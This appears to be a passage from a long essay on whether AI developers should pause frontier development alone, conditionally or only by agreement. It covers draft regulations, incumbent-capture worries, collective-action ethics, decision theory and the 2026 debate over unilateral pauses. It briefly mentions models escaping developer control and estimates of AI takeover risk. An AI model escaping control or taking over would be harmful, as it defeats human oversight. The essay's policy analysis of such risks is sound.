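2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
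3. Companies would have to take in embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. The government could stop a company from training or using more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up.

The fifth rule resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which capability advances only as fast as safety. The waiting period is at least four times the 14 days Anthropic has chosen for itself. A long wait hurts a company less if its rivals must wait too. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

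Gan's results suggest that the last two rules can increase total risk if they apply in only one country. He models a delay before new AI can help with research, and a ceiling on monthly risk that slows development when it becomes too dangerous. Each lowers the risk from the leading country's own AI. But when a foreign follower is racing, the delay raises the total risk from 80% to 87%, and the ceiling raises it to 97%. Both rules slow the leader most in the late stages of development, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up. A steady limit on research, combined with more safety work, lowers the total risk to 41%.

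The increase depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Without that assumption, the risk is about 99% in a race and no higher under either rule. Even so, the result is a reason to pair domestic limits with controls on chips and distillation, as Amodei does. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader means the follower takes almost 15 months to catch up instead of 12.

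The adjustable capability limits that OpenAI proposed in reply to Amodei would let followers catch up once the leader stopped at the limit, whereas a waiting period of the same length for everyone would leave the companies in roughly the same order. Such limits also require a measure of capability that all the companies accept. Perplexity, which OpenAI has promised to report, might help compare models, but predicting text well isn't the same as being able to do dangerous things.

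### Who would enforce a limit

The employees wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation. A commenter on its blog objected that no law allows this. The first two claims are partly about different things, since the government might be able to supervise a few American companies without being able to verify what China was doing. But it would still need legal authority to enforce a limit at home.

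Several bills would impose restraint by law. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would penalize companies that disobeyed, WLRN reports. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only to prevent foreseeable, imminent harm that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Such a law could stop a particular dangerous model but, unlike Amodei's later proposals, would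 not set a pace for the industry.

In September Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. That leaves the companies with voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company abandoned its commitments.

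### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious when market leaders ask for a slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would revive the accusation that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam made a similar accusation in November and also objected that Amodei talked at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it.

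A joint slowdown could benefit incumbents even if slowing down alone would hurt them. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so it would suffer if rivals released better models while it waited. If nobody released better models, the old ones would probably keep selling, and all the companies would save the cost of replacing them. In Gan's game, saved development costs make up two fifths of what each country gains by cooperating.

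One reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Those thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but a company would come under the rules as it grew large enough to challenge Anthropic.

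A proposal's terms are better evidence of its purpose than the proposer's motives. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they follow the rules, which would cost Anthropic money if its models did damage. He also wants to let states pass stricter laws. But Anthropic's draft bill, which Baker Botts described less than four weeks earlier, would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

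Private companies are more likely to keep to a slowdown that also benefits them, so incumbents' profits are not a sufficient reason to reject one. A slowdown would hurt newcomers, as well as customers, who would wait longer for better models. Felstead accepts that AI companies need a narrow way to coordinate on safety, but wants conditions that stop them from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. One such condition could be that an independent body, instead of the leading companies, decides when a slowdown begins and ends.

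## Can a developer have reason to hold back if its own act changes nothing?

Without an agreement, a developer that expects its rivals to race has to decide alone whether to race too. Philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether someone in that position has any moral reason to hold back if doing so would not change the outcome. Their examples are usually about weapons, pollution or voting.

### The no-difference argument

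Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (cited here in the 2003 Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that if he turns the job down, someone else will take it.

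1. An outcome gives someone a reason not to do a thing only if the outcome would be better if he did not do it.
2. Here the outcome would be the same either way, because someone else would do it or because one person's part is too small to matter.
3. So the outcome gives him no reason not to do it.

A developer uses the same argument when it says that dangerous AI will arrive whoever builds it. Glover points out that if the argument works, it could excuse almost any wicked act, including contract killing, since someone else would always be willing to do it. Yet consequentialists find it hard to refute, because they hold that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Glover, who defends consequentialism, accepts that premise and looks for cases where the act does make a difference.

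Some of those cases involve harms that come in degrees. If I run an electric heater during a power shortage, the whole community may lose its supply for a hundredth of a second longer, which nobody could notice. Glover argues that I have still done a fraction of a noticeable harm. In the example he uses to defend this, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit has now noticeably harmed anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.

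An election is different because it has a sharp threshold. A candidate who wins by 1,000 votes would have won by 999, so one supporter's vote added nothing to the victory. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) shows that the same act can help in some circumstances and add nothing in others. In his example, many people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to wounded men in a desert. While the cart has room, each pint gives every man an extra drop. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes a pint overflow.

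Either someone builds a dangerous system or no one does, but the chance of catastrophe usually varies by degree. A developer that adds one percentage point to a risk of 45% can't dismiss its contribution on the grounds that the risk would be high anyway.

The second premise can also fail because of side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can look for more useful research that his replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle may also influence his colleagues slightly, whereas an applicant who was turned down would only complain about the job market. Small effects like these can reinforce themselves in what Glover calls a spiral, as when a party does badly in an election and its remaining voters conclude that it can't win. A developer that stopped could move its researchers to safety work, and its example might influence other companies. Glover admits that side effects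 won't always settle the matter, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good overall by taking the job.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. The result would be terrible if every developer raced. But this developer proposes to race when its rivals would race anyway, and if everyone did only that, the result would be no worse than the result of its own choice. Applying the test without considering what others will do could be disastrous. For example, a state in a nuclear standoff might disarm alone, and its enemies might then destroy it.

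### A small chance of being decisive

People who say that their act will make no difference often mean only that it probably won't. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of buying a chicken from a butcher who orders 25 more each time he has sold 25. A customer who knows nothing else about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, which would make 25 more chickens suffer. On average, then, the purchase causes one chicken's worth of suffering, even though it most likely causes none.

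The same reasoning can apply to restraint. Suppose there are five developers, and restraint prevents a danger only if at least four of them hold back. The fifth developer's choice is decisive when exactly three of the other four hold back. If each of those four holds back independently with probability *p*, the chance that the fifth's choice is decisive is 4*p*³(1 − *p*).

| Chance that each of the others holds back | Chance that the fifth is decisive |
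|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36% |
| 25% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 90% | 29% |

The fifth developer's restraint matters most when the others are likely, but not certain, to hold back. If they are almost certain to hold back, they probably won't need the fifth to join them.

Even a 0.36% chance of changing the outcome may be reason enough to hold back if the stakes are high. Suppose that without successful restraint there is a 10% chance of an accident that kills a million people. The fifth developer's restraint then saves 360 lives on average if each of the others has a 10% chance of holding back, and 25,000 if each has a 50% chance.

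However, restraint that fails may do harm. Suppose the fifth developer is the most careful, and its absence raises the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points whenever fewer than three of the others hold back. That means about 1,000 more deaths on average in the 10% case and about 690 more in the 50% case. Restraint is still clearly worthwhile in the 50% case, but it does more harm than good in the 10% case.

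The table also assumes that the other four decide independently. Suppose instead that they all respond to the same government, so that half the time all four hold back and half the time none does. Each of them still has a 50% chance of holding back, but the fifth developer is never decisive.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson makes a similar objection to the chicken example. Shops and suppliers keep spare stock and throw some of it away, so they can often absorb a small change in sales without ordering more or less. One customer's chance of affecting the farm may then be far below 1 in 25, and his expected effect far below one chicken. Similarly, one of five developers can't assume that its restraint contributes 20% of the benefit of joint restraint. That estimate is close to the truth when each of the others has a 50% chance of holding back, but more than 50 times too high when each has a 10%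 chance.

Kagan concedes that his reply fails if you know what everyone else will do. If the butcher orders after every 25 sales and you know that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, your purchase has no expected effect on the chickens. Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so they are more likely than shoppers to know what the others will do. But the pauses of 2026 surprised many people, so a developer has reason to doubt that it can be certain what its rivals will do.

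Kagan also claims that every harm people cause together must involve a trigger. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current by an amount that seems too small for the victim to feel. The victim says he is not in pain when all the switches are off, and that he is in agony when they are all on. Kagan concludes that his answer must change at some switch, and that this switch makes a difference he can feel. Julia Nefsky objects that this argument resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, which seems to remain a heap after the loss of any one grain. The boundary between pain and no pain may be vague, with no single switch that makes him feel worse. Her objection matters most for gradual harms, such as people slowly leaving more decisions to AI, and less for whether a company builds a particular dangerous system.

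### What a group does together

Anyone who thinks a developer should hold back even when it has no chance of being decisive has to reject the first premise. Parfit rejected it in his 1984 chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" by judging acts together as well as singly. In *Parfit's Ethics* (2021), Chappell discusses the mistake of judging acts only singly alongside others that Parfit identified, such as ignoring small chances and imperceptible effects.

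Parfit's example resembles the earlier case of the two snipers, who shoot him at the same moment when either shot alone would have killed him. In 1984 Parfit said that they act wrongly because they harm him together, which suggested that each man acts wrongly too. By 1988 he thought that this suggestion was a mistake. If acts are judged by what would have happened without them, the two men act wrongly together, but neither acts wrongly on his own.

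Each man may still deserve blame, depending on what he intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each was wrong to agree, because doing so made the other more likely to shoot. Similarly, a company that encouraged its rivals to race can't excuse itself by saying they would now race without it.

Two people can together have an option that neither has alone, a point Parfit credits to the philosopher Frank Jackson. An industry might therefore act wrongly by racing even though no single company in it acts wrongly. Kagan objects that this leaves open what each company should do. A company is not the industry, and if it inherits the industry's duty, that duty may conflict with the company's own. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) asks whether people who each do what is right are guaranteed the best result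 they could bring about together. He argues that a revised consequentialism can guarantee this in many cases, but not all.

Kagan also rejects holding each contributor, here each developer, responsible for an equal share of the harm. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each is credited with saving five. By that count, the unnecessary fifth person should stay rather than go and save one other person who will otherwise die.

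Whether a developer should hold back alone depends heavily on what happens if nobody joins it. Parfit compares outcomes to a landscape in which higher ground is better. In a "flat valley", one person's attempt to reach higher ground does no harm if the others stay put, so he should try if there is even the slightest chance that enough of them will join him. On a "lower peak", anyone who moves alone makes things worse. A developer is on a lower peak if holding back alone does even slight harm, and the harm could be large if its absence let less careful companies set the pace.

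Suppose two developers, A and B, are both racing, and neither can improve the outcome by holding back alone. The outcome is worth 10 to the world if both hold back, 6 if both race and 0 if only one holds back. If the chance that B holds back is *p*, A's restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 6(1 − *p*). A should hold back if *p* is above 37.5%. This is like the stag hunt, except that the numbers measure how good the outcome is for everyone instead of what each company earns.

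Donald Regan objected that both developers could race in this situation and each would be doing the best it could, given what the other did. Under his alternative, cooperative utilitarianism, each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If three of the other four developers in the earlier example are willing, the fifth should hold back with them. If none is, it should take their behavior as given and do whatever is best alone, which may be to carry on. Parfit finds the theory extremely complicated and thinks we can do without it, because two people who both want the best outcome, and know that they both do, can already expect each other to aim for it.

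Fairness gives a developer another reason to hold back, but only if others are holding back. If one of several people pushing a car stops, the rest have to push harder. Glover accepts that this is unfair, but he sees nothing unfair in staying home on election day, because that doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) replies that people who care about fairness may object to free riding even if it burdens nobody. A developer that raced while its rivals paused would be more like the person who stops pushing, since it could take their customers. If all its rivals are racing, a developer that races too isn't leaving anyone else to do its share.

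### Helping without being decisive

Nefsky suggests that an act can help to bring about an outcome without deciding whether it happens. This requires that the outcome is still open and is at risk of not happening because too few people act in that way. Gunnemyr (2021) argues in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* that an act can make an outcome more "secure", meaning closer to happening. A single drive in a petrol car brings climate change slightly closer in this sense, even if the climate would change without it.

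In the five-developer case, restraint succeeds only if at least four hold back. If A holds back, only three of the other four need to join, whereas all four must if A races. A's restraint therefore brings success closer, even if it turns out that only one other company joined. This gives A a reason to hold back, but it might not be strong enough. If success remains very unlikely, A's other options may do more good.

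This reason disappears once it is impossible for the others to hold back. Rivals may be able to stop but be determined not to, and whether A then has a reason to help depends on what counts as possible. A has none if their determination makes success impossible, but still has one if all that matters is that they could choose differently.

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes two workers in separate rooms who can prevent an explosion only if both press their buttons at the same moment. Both keep reading their magazines instead, and the plant explodes. Neither could have prevented this alone, but Sartorio argues that both are responsible, because neither worker's failure to do their duty excuses the other's. If one of the buttons had been automatic and had jammed, a worker who didn't press the other button would have been to blame for not trying,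 but not for the explosion.

Two developers that both raced could be responsible for the result in the same way. But neither worker knew what the other would do, so each had good reason to press. A developer certain that its rival would race would not have that reason. Sartorio's argument is therefore better at showing that developers can't excuse themselves by blaming one another than at showing what one of them should do.

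### Two developers that think alike

A developer's choice might also be evidence of what its rival will choose. If A and B have the same information and reason in the same way, A's decision to hold back suggests that B will hold back too. This can be true even under act-act independence, where neither can influence the other.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connects this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. You can take $1,000 or leave it, and you will also receive $1 million if and only if someone has predicted that you would leave the $1,000. Lewis argues that the prediction needn't come before your choice, and that nobody has to make it. The puzzle only requires a process that could be used to predict your choice, such as watching what a replica of you does in the same position.

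Another person in your position can be that replica, as in this prisoner's dilemma. Suppose you and he are each offered $1,000, and each of you will also receive $1 million only if the other refuses the $1,000. You can't influence him, and whatever he does, you will be $1,000 richer if you accept. But if you both accept, you get $1,000 each instead of the $1 million each you would have received if you had both refused.

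In causal decision theory, you judge a choice by what it would cause. Refusing the $1,000 does nothing to make the other person refuse, so the theory favors accepting. In evidential decision theory, you judge a choice by what you should expect to happen if you make it. Let *r* be the probability that the other person chooses as you do. If you refuse, you can expect $1,000,000*r*. If you accept, you can expect $1,000,000(1 − *r*) + $1,000. Refusing has the higher expected payoff once *r* is above 50.05%, so the other person's choice has to match yours only slightly more than half the time.

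For the AI developers in the prisoner's dilemma at the start, the threshold is higher. Holding back is worth 3 to A if B also holds back, and nothing if B races. Racing is worth 4 if B holds back and 2 if both race. If B makes the same choice as A with probability *r*, A can expect 3*r* from holding back and 4 − 2*r* from racing. Evidential decision theory therefore favours restraint only if *r* is above 80%, while causal decision theory favours racing however similar the companies are.

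Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis did not take his own argument far enough. Leslie imagines an exact double in another half of the universe who is bound to do whatever he does. If Leslie wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone in the right way over here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it gets things done just as well as real causing. A causal decision theorist would answer that the stone he throws doesn't affect the other bird.

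José Luis Bermúdez has denied that the two problems are the same, while Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis's view that they are. The developers' choice doesn't depend on who is right, because the calculation above applies directly to the prisoner's dilemma.

Even someone who accepts evidential decision theory may doubt that it applies to real companies. Two copies of the same language model, given the same instructions, are nearly replicas, but AI companies have different managers, investors and views of the danger, and many people take part in each decision. Anthropic put off a training run in November 2026, and OpenAI announced no matching delay. A developer that holds back because of this argument can also expect the same only from rivals that take it seriously, and there may be none.

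Similar behaviour in the past is not enough for the evidential argument either. In the earlier example of industry-wide scares, A and B tended to slow down in the same months, but once A knows that a scare has happened, it learns nothing more about B from its own choice. The argument works only if A's decision gives it new evidence about B.

Developers that deal with each other repeatedly may not need this argument. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) uses game theory to argue that the causal answer is right if the players meet only once, but that cooperation is right if they keep meeting indefinitely. If a rival can see what a developer does now and respond later, the developer's restraint can causally influence the rival, so act-act independence no longer holds.

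### Refusing to take part

Many people would refuse the chemical weapons job without working out any of this. They think some things are so bad that a person must not take part in them, whatever anyone else does. Glover calls one version of this view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's Nobel lecture. Solzhenitsyn said that an ordinary, courageous person refuses to take part in the lie. The Gospel Coalition's *What can truth do in world like this* quotes a translation in which he says the lie may "even dominate the world, but not through me". By this principle, a developer that believes it is helping to build something catastrophic should stop, even if the catastrophe will happen anyway.

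The principle still takes consequences into account, since the reason for refusing is that the result would be terrible, but it adds that a person's own part in causing the result matters too. The main difficulty is that other people may suffer because of the refusal. Glover discusses an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a traveller comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers will free the others if he agrees to shoot one captive himself, but all twenty will die if he refuses. Williams thinks it is not obvious that he should agree, because someone who treats his deepest moral feelings as mere discomfort loses his integrity. Glover replies that people can examine such a feeling and decide that it is mistaken without losing their integrity. He would admire a man who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but would still think he had made the wrong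 decision.

A developer that says it must stay at the frontier because its rivals are less careful is comparing itself to the traveller. But the traveller knows that nineteen people will live if he shoots, whereas the developer is only guessing that its presence makes AI safer. By arguing this way, the developer also gives up the claim that its choice makes no difference. If that claim were true, nobody outside the company would lose anything that matters morally if it refused, and Glover's objection that others suffer when someone refuses in order to keep their own hands clean would not apply. The developer would then have to defend taking part by what it gains for itself.

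## Should a developer stop alone, stop on conditions or wait for others?

A developer that stays in the race because its rivals are less careful is claiming that its own choice matters. The blogger Scott Alexander made a detailed case of this kind in *Against SURA* (2026), published on 31 October, and people were still arguing about it in December. He coined "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness", for a view he opposes. He describes it as the view that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop, its employees must quit, and a country that takes it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not anyone else does the same.

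### The lead that a careful company would give up

Alexander sorts the available strategies into two groups. Plan A is to work for a global pause, ideally one that lasts decades. If nobody achieves that, Plan C is for the companies that care most about alignment to agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that cares less. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, with help from the very capable AI they had by then, and release their system just before the others caught up. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race can't be stopped.

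He wants people to work for Plan A and keep Plan C ready. By his account, people worried about AI mostly prepared for Plan C until about 2023, when the public's reaction to ChatGPT made a global pause look more achievable. He thinks they now put too much weight on a pause. If the careful companies stop and nobody follows, no careful company will be in the lead when Plan C is needed. He says some people would give up this fallback for an "infinitesimal" increase in the chance of a global pause, or for no increase.

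This position is incompatible with act-outcome independence. If it made no difference which company led, the world would lose nothing when a careful one dropped out. Alexander comes close to accepting act-act independence for a company that stops alone, since he expects its example to have little influence on the race. But he denies collective independence, because he thinks everyone could avoid the danger by pausing together, and a few careful companies could at least reduce it by using their joint lead well.

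Alexander has favored joint restraint before. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause proposes negotiating one with China, but the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause until the supporter loses patience. Alexander's critics now accuse him of making the same mistake as the opponent.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

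Three days later, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea and had admitted this late in his post. In Irving's stronger version, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and to its products instead of dismissing them. If this doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

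The company would also define the pause for itself. Irving thinks this makes the pause much easier to start than a coordinated one, because managers can describe what stops in terms of their existing teams and projects. They would say from the start that they want to work with other companies and countries on a stronger definition. Over time, the definition would become more compatible with what the others were doing.

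Irving denies that act-act independence is certain, since a pause intended to make other developers pause would be pointless if they could not respond. His proposal doesn't require confidence that they will pause. If they carry on, the company that paused has lost some time, but it still has its staff, its income and whatever its researchers learned about alignment during the pause.

Alexander's objection still partly applies to this version. A company that pauses for three months and then resumes may have lost three months of a lead that it will need later. But that loss is much smaller than the one he describes, and its size depends on how long the pause lasts.

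### Why a promise to stop may be no easier to obtain

A company could avoid even that loss by promising to stop only if the others do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said something close to this in a January 2026 interview, which Shapira plays in *Special Report*, an episode of his podcast on AI risk. Emily Chang asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He answered, "I think so," but added that it would take coordination, which was hard.

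That was Hassabis's answer to a hypothetical question, and it does not bind the company. A policy lead at Google DeepMind later replied with a mocking meme to a post supporting a coordinated slowdown. Shapira complained that this left outsiders unable to tell whether Hassabis had been speaking for the company.

Irving disputes that a conditional promise is easier to obtain than a pause. The promise seems easier because any company willing to stop outright should also be willing to stop if everyone else does, and some companies will agree to stop only on that condition. But Irving argues that a company that makes the promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and use game theory to interpret it. In his view, companies don't usually act on evidence of that kind.

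The pauses of 2026 show how hard it could be to tell whether another developer has stopped. If Anthropic had promised to stop training whenever OpenAI did, it would have had to decide within days whether OpenAI's 11-day pause in September counted. If OpenAI had made the same promise, it would have had to decide whether Anthropic had stopped in November, when Anthropic postponed one large training run but continued smaller-scale research. A company that stands to lose money by stopping will probably interpret a doubtful case in its own favour. Managers who decide to pause unconditionally only have to tell their own teams to stop.

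Two conditional promises can also leave both developers waiting. If A promises to stop when B stops, and B promises to stop when A stops, both can carry on without breaking their word. One of them has to stop first, or they have to agree on a date to stop together.

Irving's own version needs a similar judgement when the company decides whether to resume. A fixed end date would make that decision easier. For example, a company could pause for three months and extend the pause only if named rivals had announced their own. If the evidence was still unclear after three months, training would resume, but the rivals would at least have seen a real pause.

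### Four policies

The dispute is easier to follow if we separate four things that a developer might do.

| Policy | If rivals hold back too | If rivals carry on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | Everyone has stopped | The developer loses its lead and its influence on how others build AI | It has no fallback |
| Stop for a time and watch | The developer extends its pause | It resumes with a smaller lead | It has to judge whether rivals have followed |
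| Promise to stop if others do | The developer stops as well | It loses almost nothing | Everyone may wait for someone else |
| Continue until there is an agreement | The developer joins the agreement | It keeps its lead and keeps adding to the danger | The agreement may come too late |

Alexander mostly criticizes the first policy, and Irving defends the second. Alexander himself favors a variant of the fourth, in which the careful companies would keep going until they had an agreement, either global or among themselves. Amodei is also closest to the fourth. He rejects a full pause and wants a law that binds every company, although Anthropic has slowed down somewhat in the meantime.

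### How likely rivals must be to follow

We can compare the second policy with simply continuing. Let *p* be the probability that rivals follow a temporary pause, *B* the gain if they do and *L* the loss if they do not. The pause is worthwhile if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* is 10 and *L* is 1, *p* must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. If the developer never resumed, and this raised *L* to 10, *p* would have to exceed 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it matters whether the pause can end. A person could reasonably think that rivals have a 20% chance of following, and so favour a temporary pause and oppose a permanent one.

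The formula compares pausing with continuing, but a conditional promise might be better than either. Suppose such a promise has no downside and a 5% chance of leading to the same joint pause. It is then worth 0.5 on average, and the temporary pause is better only if *p* is above about 14%. A developer could also do both, by pausing now and promising to extend the pause if others join.

The probability *p* should count only cases in which rivals hold back because of the pause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that rivals will slow down after a developer pauses, but a 25% chance that they would have slowed down anyway because of their own accidents. The pause then causes joint restraint only 5% of the time. If the pause has no effect in cases where rivals would have slowed down anyway, the average gain is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the average loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the pause isn't worthwhile. Crediting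 the pause with the full 30% would raise the average gain to 3 and make the pause look clearly worthwhile.

*L* might also be negative, in which case the pause would help the world even if nobody followed, however small *p* is. In Gan's three-developer model, one developer's near-halt lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57% even though its rivals kept racing. Alexander expects the opposite, because he thinks a careful company's absence makes the final system more dangerous.

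The answer also depends on whose gains and losses we count. The public might gain 10 from joint restraint and lose 1 from a failed pause, while the company would gain 2 and lose 3. The company would want to pause only if *p* were above 60%, even though the public would want it to pause if *p* were above about 9%. A government could close this gap by compensating the company or by requiring its rivals to stop too.

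Finally, the formula treats following as all or nothing. In practice, one rival might pause while another speeds up, and a pause that fails this year might make the next one harder or easier to arrange.

### What a few months of lead are worth

Much of the disagreement is about how much safer a careful company could make AI in the few months before its rivals caught up. Alexander thinks that time would be valuable because the company could do its research with AI that was almost superintelligent. Speaking for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He doesn't think people are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI helping with the research.

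Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if everyone races to the end and 5% if everyone pauses. A careful company has a six-month lead, which it plans to spend on safety at the last moment. If it pauses alone for six weeks now and its rivals keep their pace, it uses up a quarter of that lead and, we assume, loses a quarter of the benefit.

| Chance of catastrophe if the company later spends its full lead on safety | *p* needed for a six-week pause | *p* needed for a permanent stop |
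|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 56% |
| 45% | 3% | 11% |

In the first row, the lead is worth 25 percentage points. If rivals follow, the risk falls from 25% to 5%, so *B* is 20. If they don't, the six-week pause loses a quarter of the 25 points, so *L* is 6.25, and a permanent stop loses all 25. In the second row, the lead is worth only five points, so the company loses little by pausing and gains much more if the others join it.

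So even if two people both think rivals have a 10% chance of following a pause, one who agrees with Alexander about the value of a lead can reject the pause while one who agrees with Lifland would accept it.

The first row also assumes that the company will certainly stop at the last moment and use its lead for safety work. Alexander lists ensuring this among Plan C's requirements. If the chance of this is only 50%, the lead is worth half as much on average, and the *p* needed for a six-week pause falls from 24% to about 9%. Commercial pressure could easily be strongest at the last moment, because the company would be choosing not to sell the most valuable product in the world.

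The company would also have to know when its rivals were about to catch up. If it believed it had six months but had only four, a less careful company would release its system first, and the safety research might go unused. It could guard against this by releasing two months early, but that would leave less time for the research.

### Pausing now or later

Since Plan C also ends in a pause, Alexander and Irving disagree partly about timing. The argument for waiting is that a month of safety research achieves more when researchers have better AI to help them and can study the dangerous system itself. A company that pauses early may also use up its lead and its investors' patience before they matter most. If two careful companies had a joint lead of only two months, they could lose three quarters of it by both pausing for six weeks.

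The case for starting now is that companies and governments may not know how to stop later. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) says he would probably slow down already, to give people time to build the security and oversight that a harder stop would need. Christiano helped to invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He also warns that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds.

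If Christiano is right, an early pause can make a later one more likely to succeed. OpenAI's pauses in August and September gave it practice in stopping training and securing its systems. A company that first tried this during an emergency would probably do it worse. This benefit doesn't depend on whether rivals follow, so it reduces *L*.

Lifland recommends a similar sequence for a whole country. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down too. Like Irving, Lifland argues that we can't treat a rival's choice as fixed before anyone has tried to change it. He also denies, more firmly than Alexander, that a small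 group could make the risk acceptable on its own.

The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to last forever, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who fear a permanent pause to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also argues that badly designed rules would usually slow AI by accident, and that this matters far less than failing to stop a dangerous system.

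Her argument is most convincing for a pause that a government or company can reverse. A global ban with its own inspectors and penalties might be harder to lift. But a pause that is easy to end may also end too soon, which is a problem for anyone who thinks making AI safe will take many years.

### Whether careful companies should try to win

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects more to the thinking behind Plan C than to its chances of success. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares it with openly nationalist calls for America to win the race. He finds Alexander's version wiser and more considered, but says the two are the same in practice. In both, people who see themselves as the good guys build powerful AI quickly so that the bad guys don't build it first.

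Buterin bases his objection on essays Alexander wrote in the 2010s. One of them distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone, from asymmetric ones, such as reasoned argument, which work better for the side that is right. By that standard, a lead in AI is a symmetric weapon, because a reckless company that believes in its own virtue can gain a lead as well as a careful company can. Buterin also draws on the golden rule, asking people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks people in Bay Area AI circles have moved from trying to build large coalitions to trusting small ones.

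Buterin's argument is mainly about what happens when everybody reasons in this way. It implies that developers would do better under a rule they could all accept, which contradicts collective independence. But it doesn't settle what a single company should do if its rivals ignore the rule. Glover and Lyons found the same difficulty with the question "What if everyone did that?" Buterin would also need to show that a company's restraint makes its rivals less likely to race, or that the company has a reason to hold back whatever its rivals do.

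Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also speeds up its rivals, so he rejects the assumption that one developer's actions don't affect another's (act-act independence). He considers the safety practices Anthropic spreads "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think they make up for the extra speed. If he is right, a company that stopped would at least no longer be speeding up its rivals.

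A more direct objection to Plan C is that actions that help bring about a global pause may also help this fallback. A researcher who resigns in public weakens the company's safety team, for instance, but may also alarm the remaining managers and make them more willing to use their lead to work on safety. Alexander is right that the two plans can conflict, but that doesn't mean every resignation or short pause weakens Plan C.

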